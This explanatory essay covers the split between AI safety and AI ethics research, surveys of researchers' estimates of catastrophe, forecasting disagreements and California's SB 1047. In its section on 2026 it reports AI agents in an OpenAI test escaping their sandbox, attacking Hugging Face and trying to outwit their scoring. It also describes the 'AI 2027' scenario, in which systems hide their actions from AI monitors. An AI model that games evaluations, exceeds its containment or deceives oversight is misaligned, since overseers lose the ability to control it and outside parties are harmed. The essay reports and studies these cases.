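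The evidence on governments is more mixed. Between June and November 2023, members of the US Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and interference in elections. Introducing a bill takes little effort, but the choice of subjects doesn't suggest that concern about extinction had displaced everything else. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers argued that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle those threats. That is reasonable if those other bodies do the work, but a prominent summit still focused mostly on extreme risks.

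*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human-like, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can push documented harms out of view. The review treats the Zurich result as evidence that individuals are not distracted from such harms, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. The grants and bills of 2023 make a large effect on those institutions less likely, but they cover less than a year and don't show what would have happened without the letters.

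### Who writes with whom

Co-authorship is a strict measure of contact between researchers, since people who write a paper together usually have to agree on a question and a method. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Nine of these cover AI or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or security.

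Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. Because the keywords let in many irrelevant papers, they then used a language model to remove those whose main topic was neither field, which left 6,442. They labeled papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and the 609 (9.5 percent) that matched both lists as mixed. They labeled each author the same way, based on the keywords in all of that author's papers. The network of authors includes the 4,564 people who had at least two papers in the collection.

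Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of co-author links that join two people with the same label. It was 83.1 percent. The collection has 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors, so random pairing would put only about half of the links inside a group. To test whether chance could explain the result, Roytburg and Miller kept every collaboration in place and reassigned the labels at random 1,000 times. The shuffled networks almost never reached 83.1 percent.

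The separation is therefore probably real, but the figure exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller write that more than four in five collaborations take place between people who work exclusively on safety or ethics. But some 51 percent of the 4,564 authors are mixed, meaning that their papers match keywords from both lists. The separate figures for safety authors (73.5 percent) and ethics authors (68.2 percent) combine to 83.1 percent if the calculation recognises only two groups. The calculation thus either leaves out the mixed authors or assigns them to the field they resemble more. Either way, it does not count these authors, who do most to connect the fields, as a separate group.

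Part of the result also comes from how authors were labelled. Co-authors share the keywords of their joint paper, which makes them more likely to get the same label. If the published definition were applied strictly, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper in the collection together, because it would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. Yet nearly 17 percent of the links in the calculation cross between the groups, so Roytburg and Miller probably applied a looser rule. Shuffling the labels does not correct for the effect of shared keywords, because it also breaks the connection between authors' labels and their joint papers.

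The safety keywords include "existential risk" and "loss of control", but also "interpretability", "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and "testing". A researcher can work on any of the last three without having a view on extinction. The map therefore shows a division between technical and social research at least as much as one between people who fear a catastrophe and people who don't.

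Roytburg and Miller's claim that the bridges between the fields are fragile has less support. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors that connect safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that 88.1 percent pass through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. (Their abstract attributes a similar figure to 5 percent of papers, but the data they report concern authors.) This is weak evidence that the fields depend on a handful of go-betweens, because the figure was 86.4 percent even in the networks with shuffled labels. Well-connected people lie on most short routes in almost any network. The 1.7-point difference is statistically significant but small.

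In another comparison, they rewired the network at random while keeping each author's number of partners the same, and the figure fell to 77.0 percent. Collaboration in this research is thus more concentrated around a few people than chance would produce, but this is true of the whole network and need not be related to the division between safety and ethics.

Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors from the network. After 100 removals, the share of chains that passed through the top 1 percent fell from 58.0 percent to zero, which they took as a sign of extreme fragility. But the top 1 percent is only about 46 people, so the 100 removals probably included all of them, and the share also fell to zero in the shuffled and rewired networks. The top 5 percent's share fell more slowly in the real network than in the rewired ones, the opposite of what they write.

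Their figures on distance are mixed. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are connected, compared with 21.5 percent expected under random labels. The figure is 23.6 percent for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0 percent for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics researcher is slightly easier to reach from the safety side than from within ethics. Much of the apparent distance between the fields comes from how closely safety researchers work with one another.

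Co-authorship data also miss people who read and use each other's work without writing together, and conference proceedings leave out journal articles, technical reports and most preprints. Someone has to read the papers to learn whether researchers ignore or attack the other field.

### How papers treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers to measure the split. Kasirzadeh is the philosopher who distinguished decisive from accumulative risk. The 1,775 ethics papers are the full proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the researchers assembled 1,780 safety papers, including preprints, from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and other sources.

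They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. "Integration" is how far it brings the concerns of both into one framework. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, which gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
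| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text could not be obtained. Coexisting papers address concerns from both fields without examining where they conflict. Bridging papers discuss the disagreements and look for problems the fields could work on together. Confrontational papers reject the other side's perspective, for instance by arguing that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

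Disengaged papers make up 95.4 percent of the total. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions, but the scoring cannot measure intent. A paper about errors in facial recognition that never mentions runaway AI counts as disengaged, and so does a paper about training robots that never mentions discrimination. Most specialised papers in any science don't discuss neighbouring fields. Without figures for other pairs of neighbouring fields, nobody can tell whether 95.4 percent is unusual.

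OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna scored the papers. To check it, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores when convinced, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. They describe this as independent verification, but they had seen the model's answers before they settled on their final scores. The earlier figures, which show only modest agreement, are therefore the better guide.

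This barely affects the finding that most papers ignore the other field, because the majority is so large. The counts for the rare modes are less certain. The check covered only 100 of the disengaged papers, too few to rule out an error rate of two or three percent. At three percent, about 100 of the disengaged papers would be misclassified, more than any of the rare modes contains.

The difference in confrontation is large enough to take seriously. Twenty-six ethics papers confront the safety field, while six safety papers confront the ethics field. Those are 5.5 percent and 0.9 percent of the papers that mention the other field. Safety papers mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety (40 percent against 25 percent), but usually only in passing. The difference in confrontation is in the same direction as Häggström's impression that calls for the other camp to be quiet come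 mostly from ethicists. It may also reflect the kinds of papers each field publishes, since ethics papers normally criticize other people's assumptions and a technical paper on robustness has little room to do so. The 26 papers are also too small a share of the nearly 1,800 ethics papers to show that the field as a whole is hostile.

Ethics and safety researchers work on several of the same problems. Both want to explain how a model reaches its output, but ethics researchers ask whether the explanation helps a person affected by an automated decision, while safety researchers look inside the model for ways to monitor and control it. Both also criticize poor benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and training data that outsiders cannot inspect. On governance, ethics papers tend to cover who is liable, and safety papers how to keep a system reliable.

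The two sides engage each other most directly on human values. About 31 percent of bridging papers and the same share of confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of disengaged papers. Bridging papers may use a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, to address the ethical question of whose preferences should count. Confrontational papers express doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target.

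Engineering is different, because a fifth of the disengaged papers deal with making models robust but none of the bridging papers do. The gap matters because safeguards can interfere with one another. For example, methods that reduce toxic speech in language models have biased the models' predictions against marginalised groups, which a safety researcher who tests only for toxicity would miss.

Papers that take up the other field rarely deny its risks. Another language model made 1,254 judgements about the stance of the 163 papers in the rare modes towards particular risks and remedies. About 71 percent of the judgements were endorsements, 26 percent were conditional, and only 1.4 percent were disputes. Nobody compared these judgements with an independent human reading, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. They suggest that the fields argue more about priorities and conditions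 than about whether the other side's problems exist.

The language of the two fields has also grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform, so the similarity doesn't necessarily mean that the ideas are converging.

### An association for both fields

The two analyses of papers are not fully independent, since 1,349 of the papers Roytburg and Miller studied come from ethics conferences that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used. But they measured different things, and both found that most researchers keep to their own side. Open hostility in papers is rare, and the experiments found no consistent sign that extinction stories make the public care less about present harms. The public quarrel of 2023 is a poor guide to how most researchers behave in print.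 It took place largely in open letters, magazines and social media, which neither analysis covers, so the studies can't show that it was milder than it looked.

If lack of contact is the larger problem, researchers need shared places to work more than an end to their dispute. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit founded in 2024 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as president, is trying to provide one. Participants in its first conference, in Paris in February 2025, included Hinton and Bengio, along with Margaret Mitchell and Kate Crawford, who had both criticised talk of existential risk.

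Roytburg and Miller presented their map of co-authorship at the second conference, in 2026. They praised the association but noted that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They proposed sessions requiring technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. Their data end in 2025, too early to show whether people who met in Paris went on to publish together.

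## How likely researchers think a catastrophe is, and why they differ

Researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ enormously. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given 99 percent. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts it below 1 percent. These two estimates are little evidence of what the typical author of an AI paper thinks, so several groups have run surveys.

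### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey. The team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at any of five leading conferences or in one journal, and offered $50 for a response. They received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15 percent.

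Each respondent saw one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the answers cover disempowerment as well as extinction.

| Wording in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
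| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Of 19,874 people invited, 2,052 (10 percent) answered, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On the general question, the median was now 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent.

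Opinion shifted less than the doubling of the median suggests. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a median tends to jump straight from 5 to 10 percent. In 2023, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, answered 10 percent or more. In 2024, 51 percent did so across the three wordings combined.

Respondents worried more about nearer harms. In 2023, 86 percent thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 71 percent said the same of AI worsening economic inequality. In 2024, 83 percent expressed that level of concern about false information and 77 percent about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, but only 46 percent about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a different survey of more than 4,000 researchers, in which just 3 percent named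 existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. The results are compatible, since a person can give a disaster a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about other harms.

The respondents also disagreed on a remedy. In 2024, 72 percent wanted more AI safety research, but when AI Impacts asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose faster, 29 percent the current speed and 34 percent slower.

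### What wording and self-selection do to the numbers

The median and mean probabilities given in 2023 were higher for a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI than for a catastrophe caused by AI in general. This is inconsistent, because the general category includes the specific one and must be at least as probable. Different people answered the two questions, but with groups this large, chance would rarely produce a three-point difference in the mean. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

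Other wording effects are larger. Respondents in 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is presumably made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were far lower when the question included examples of improbable events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, which may make them somewhat less susceptible to these effects, but their median estimate of 5 percent clearly isn't a measurement like a failure rate.

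*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an extreme case of self-selection at Harvard. Before the event began, the audience answered nearly the same question as the researchers, and its median answer was around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure. The wording was slightly different and the audience answered more than two years later, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction were likely to give high numbers anyway.

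To guard against this, AI Impacts described the subject in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. Of those who answered any question in 2023, 95 percent reached the end, so few quit in annoyance at the questions on extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes the better argument that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so committed worriers did not produce the headline figure. People who had studied in Asia replied less often than others and gave higher estimates, which would bias the result downwards. None of this shows what the 85 percent who did not reply thought, or the 90 percent who did not reply a year later.

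One result from 2023 is best ignored because it conflicts with another figure from the same survey. Grace and colleagues report that 71 percent of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance. They also report a median of 5 percent for the same group on the same question, but if the first figure were right, the median would have to be above 10 percent.

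### The dispute over funding and framing

Open Philanthropy, which also funds work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 survey. Critics interviewed for Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* said the questions reflected the outlook of such backers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outdo people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

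Dietterich's objection applies to a separate question about the long-run effects of such machines, but not to the three questions in the table, which ask about AI advances without that assumption. Van Erven's objection applies to two of those three. The third names a mechanism and gave higher numbers, so adding more detail to the other two might not have lowered theirs.

AI Impacts responds to criticism of its funding by saying that it could easily find money for this kind of work and spent much of it on paying respondents, in order to reduce bias. This reasonably answers the suspicion that it adjusted results to please a funder, but not the milder complaint that people who care about extinction will choose to ask about it. Margaret Mitchell also pointed out that AI Impacts had not invited authors from the two main AI ethics conferences. The surveys therefore describe mainstream technical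 researchers and leave out much of one side of the dispute.

Dietterich also doubted that respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, largely accepts that the numbers are guesses. She defends them by arguing that the public had often heard that nobody working in AI was worried, and that governments must act on somebody's guesses anyway. The surveys do show that some people working in AI are worried, but a government cannot use them to decide whether to plan for a risk of 5 percent or 0.05 percent.

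### The adversarial collaboration

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, found large differences between specialists and generalist forecasters. To find out why informed people disagree so much, it brought together 22 people from the two groups in April and May 2023 for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly look for the questions that would change their minds. It published the results in 2024, and the study appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

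The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes weeks of argument between a "concerned" group of specialists and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. The argument barely changed either group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which went from about 25 percent to 20 percent in the concerned group and from about 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent among the sceptics.

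The participants then looked for events before 2030 that would narrow their disagreement. One of the strongest candidates was whether independent evaluators would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning the answer to even a good question like this would close only about one point of the twenty-point gap.

Some arithmetic shows why. Let C be the catastrophe and e the evaluators' finding. A consistent forecaster's overall probability must equal the average of what he or she would believe after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

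P(C) = P(C|e)P(e) + P(C|not e)P(not e)

Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and a sceptic puts it at 0.12 percent. These are the final medians of the two sides, and the other inputs in this example are invented. Both forecasters think there is a 20 percent chance of e, the event that evaluators find the ability. The concerned forecaster would move to 32 percent if e happened and to 17 percent if it did not, which averages to the starting estimate because 0.32 × 0.2 + 0.17 × 0.8 = 0.20. The sceptic would move to 0.4 percent or 0.05 percent, and 0.004 × 0.2 + 0.0005 × 0.8 = 0.0012. If the evaluators find the ability, the sceptic's estimate more than triples, but the gap between the two forecasters widens from about 20 percentage points to nearly 32. If they don't, the gap narrows to about 17. The average of these two gaps, weighted by the chance of each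 result, equals the starting gap.

The same result holds for other invented numbers, as long as both sides agree on P(e) and the concerned forecaster's estimate stays above the sceptic's. A test should narrow the gap only if they also disagree about how it will turn out. Suppose the concerned forecaster gives e a 40 percent chance, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 26 percent if e happens and 16 percent if it doesn't. The sceptic gives e a 10 percent chance, and would put the risk at 0.75 percent if it happens and 0.05 percent if it doesn't. If the true chance of e is 25 percent, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap falls from 19.9 points to 18.3.

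Most of the disagreement came from what the participants expected after 2030 and from their general views of how the world changes. The sceptics thought that large changes usually come slowly and leave people time to adapt, while the concerned group thought that AI could break that pattern. The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasised that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe over that period. The sceptics' median estimate was 30 percent, against 40 percent for the concerned group, though these estimates covered a wider set of outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the danger will arrive this century.

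With only 22 participants, the medians are not estimates of what any wider group believes. But the exercise does show that, at least among people this well informed, the disagreement is unlikely to be due to not having heard the other side's arguments.

### Familiarity with safety research

Field proposed that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 answers, about 10 percent. Two-thirds came from academic researchers. Häggström had relied on a theory about self-preservation called "instrumental convergence". Only 21 percent of respondents knew the term fairly well or well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

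People less familiar with AI safety ideas tended to worry less. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field describes two clusters of belief, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an agent that may escape control.

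The relation is weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about a twentieth of the variation in answers. Some of the correlation could come from the ten or so respondents who were safety researchers, since they know the vocabulary and tend to be worried. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. Field gave participants short texts on AI, most of them warnings, and found no clear change in their views. This result gives little support to his explanation, though five minutes of reading is a poor test of it.

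Field's respondents agreed more on what researchers should do. About 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43 percent thought people overstate those risks.

### Speed, diffusion and control

The best-known opponents know each other's arguments. Hinton and Bengio share Häggström's worry about superhuman systems with harmful goals, and argue that nobody yet has a reliable way to prevent them. LeCun replies that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that a dangerous system would need, and that engineers will make later designs safe step by step, as they did with aircraft. They disagree about whether present methods lead to such systems and whether control is an ordinary engineering problem.

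Two works published in April 2025 present opposing views in more detail. In "AI 2027", Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors describe a scenario in which an American laboratory automates its own programming early in 2027 and has a superintelligence by around the end of that year. In one ending the system kills nearly everyone, and in the other the laboratory slows down and people keep control. In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will change society as much as electricity did, but over decades and under human control.

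Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect AI progress to accelerate through a feedback loop in which AI systems that do research build better ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think the loop will run into limits because many advances depend on real-world experience, which a laboratory can't speed up. They also warn that a model may pass a bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job.

The "normal technology" view centres on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and banks to adopt AI at least as cautiously, because their work is regulated and mistakes can do serious harm. This argument is persuasive about jobs and growth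 but less reassuring about danger, because in "AI 2027" the decisive steps happen inside one laboratory, which can use its own model the day training ends.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's intelligence from its power. They argue that a capable system can do great damage only if people give it access, and that people can limit this access with computer security methods such as minimal permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. In "AI 2027" those methods fail because the people in charge increasingly rely on AI systems to do the monitoring, and the systems hide what they are doing. The two teams later wrote a joint essay in which they agreed, among other things, that a very strong general AI built in the near future would not be a normal technology. They still disagree about whether anyone will build one soon.

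### What the events of 2026 add

AI has progressed faster in mathematics than most researchers predicted. In 2023, they gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem without human help within 27 years. By September 2026, people were already using AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Some of that work may have had more human help than the survey question allowed, but 27 years now looks far too long. This supports Kokotajlo's side on speed but is little evidence about diffusion.

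The evidence on control comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents got out of their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the groups found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scoring them and to outwit it.

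Critics who call existential risk speculative usually argue that the behaviour safety researchers describe exists only in thought experiments. That is much harder to maintain after July, when deployed safeguards failed and hundreds of agents worked together against a real company in pursuit of a goal nobody had intended. Critics also argue that nobody has shown how such behaviour would lead to human extinction, or how probable that is. That criticism still holds. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, they were trying to get a better score, and nothing in the findings points to a plan for lasting power over people. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call the incident a containment failure that better security might have prevented. But their case for control depends on such security, and a leading laboratory did not have it.

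The newest personal forecasts are high. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with his concern and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there was neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Chivers (2026) reported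 in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

These figures have different time limits and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless. They also come from people who chose to speak. Irving and Nanda gave theirs in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that acknowledges that it used its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The forecasts show that some people inside the laboratories, who have seen the systems at work, are seriously worried. But they are judgements about the same uncertain steps, not separate evidence that those steps will happen.

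The only poll of a wider group since July is a small one by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. About 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible, and 8 percent not at all, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the most advanced development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. The two figures would be consistent if others wanted a complete halt. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Most respondents thought the main dangers were how people might use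 AI and how its spread might affect society. Similarly, the AI Impacts respondents had worried more about deepfakes than about a system with the wrong goals.

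## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

In 2024 California's legislators had to decide whether an AI catastrophe was likely enough to regulate against, while researchers' estimates of the probability ranged from almost zero to near certainty. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions before training a model and before releasing it. The Assembly passed the final version by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

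### How the bill worked

The final text, the California State Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model also became the developer of a covered model. Wiener said at a June hearing that, as far as anyone knew, no model this large existed yet, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

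The bill required developers to guard against "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale as those cyberattacks from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Comparably grave harms counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin gave the example of a model that pieces together obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon, which would still count. He worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors.

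Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The developer published a redacted version, and the state's attorney general could ask for the full text.

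The bill required developers to test a covered model before release, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. They could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they made that judgement themselves, since the bill required no licence or government approval before release. From 2026, an outside auditor would examine the company's compliance every year, a senior officer would sign an annual statement, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Cloud companies had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

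Employees could report concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner without retaliation. Contractors and unpaid advisers had the same protection, which covered reports of dangers even when no law had been broken.

The attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, these maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. A developer was not automatically liable when someone misused its model. A court would ask whether it had taken "reasonable care", partly by comparing its protocol with those of developers of similar models.

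### What the amendments removed

The bill had been considerably stricter in the spring. Under the version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), each developer would have had to decide, before training, whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability" in the model. A developer that could do so would have certified this under penalty of perjury and been exempt from most of the other duties. Industry groups called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee's staff answered that a developer could simply conclude that it could not rule out the danger, adopt the safeguards and start training.

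| When (2024) | What Wiener removed | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Coverage of models that perform as well as a 10²⁶-operation model | A minimum cost of $100 million |
| Early June | The duty to "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities | "Reasonable assurance" |
| Mid-June | The exemption for models that developers could show to be safe | The same duties for all covered models, with outside audits from 2028 |
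| August | The Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | An existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| August | The penalty of perjury, and fines where there was neither harm nor imminent danger | Ordinary signed statements, and fines only after harm or imminent danger |
| August | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in American injury law |
| August | Uniform public price lists for access to models and computing power | Nothing |

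The minimum cost addressed a fear that the law would soon cover small companies as computing became cheaper, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi, a supporter of the bill, expected the change to matter little because the biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million.

The August changes were more substantial. They replaced "reasonable assurance", which comes close to a promise about the result, with "reasonable care", which concerns what the developer did. A careful company whose model caused a disaster would therefore have had a better defence. The changes also limited fines, so the state could no longer punish a careless developer until harm had occurred or was imminent, though it could still ask a court to order the developer to stop.

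Some changes made the bill stricter. Developers originally had to send their protocols only to the regulator, but the August version also required them to publish redacted copies. The final text also moved the first audits up from 2028 to 2026.

### Supporters and opponents

The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award split over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. Stuart Russell also supported the bill. A letter to Newsom argued that testing the most powerful models for severe harms was feasible. California Compute, a site that defends the bill, attributes the letter to Hinton, Bengio and employees of leading laboratories. Andrew Ng and LeCun thought the law should regulate how people use AI rather than the underlying technology. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, feared the bill would harm open-source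 software and the university research that depends on it.

Most of the companies objected to the bill. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with their concerns, and Meta warned that the bill would make California a bad place to develop AI. ThePrint reported that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. Elon Musk, who owned a competing laboratory, said that California "should probably pass" the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

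In a letter to Newsom after the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. It liked the requirement that companies publish their safety protocols, because nothing then stopped a company from misleading the public about its safety tests. It disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and it worried that vague auditing rules could distract from the main dangers. It also thought the bill's supporters had been slow to see how much opposition burdensome or illogical rules would create.

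The dispute over SB 1047 did not follow the division between AI ethics and AI safety. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill, had organised the extinction statement of 2023. Another sponsor, Economic Security California Action, argued mainly about corporate power. Its director said in *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) that large technology companies had put profit above the public interest for decades. The service workers' union SEIU backed the bill at the June hearing, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was prepared to back it if Wiener amended it. These groups could support a bill against mass-casualty weapons because it also made companies answerable to the state and protected employees who spoke out. Democrats were also divided. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) in Washington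 wrote that the amended bill still had substantial problems.

Releasing models openly divided people more sharply. A developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Wiener limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection therefore assured open-source programmers in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the models they downloaded would not contain a permanent kill switch.

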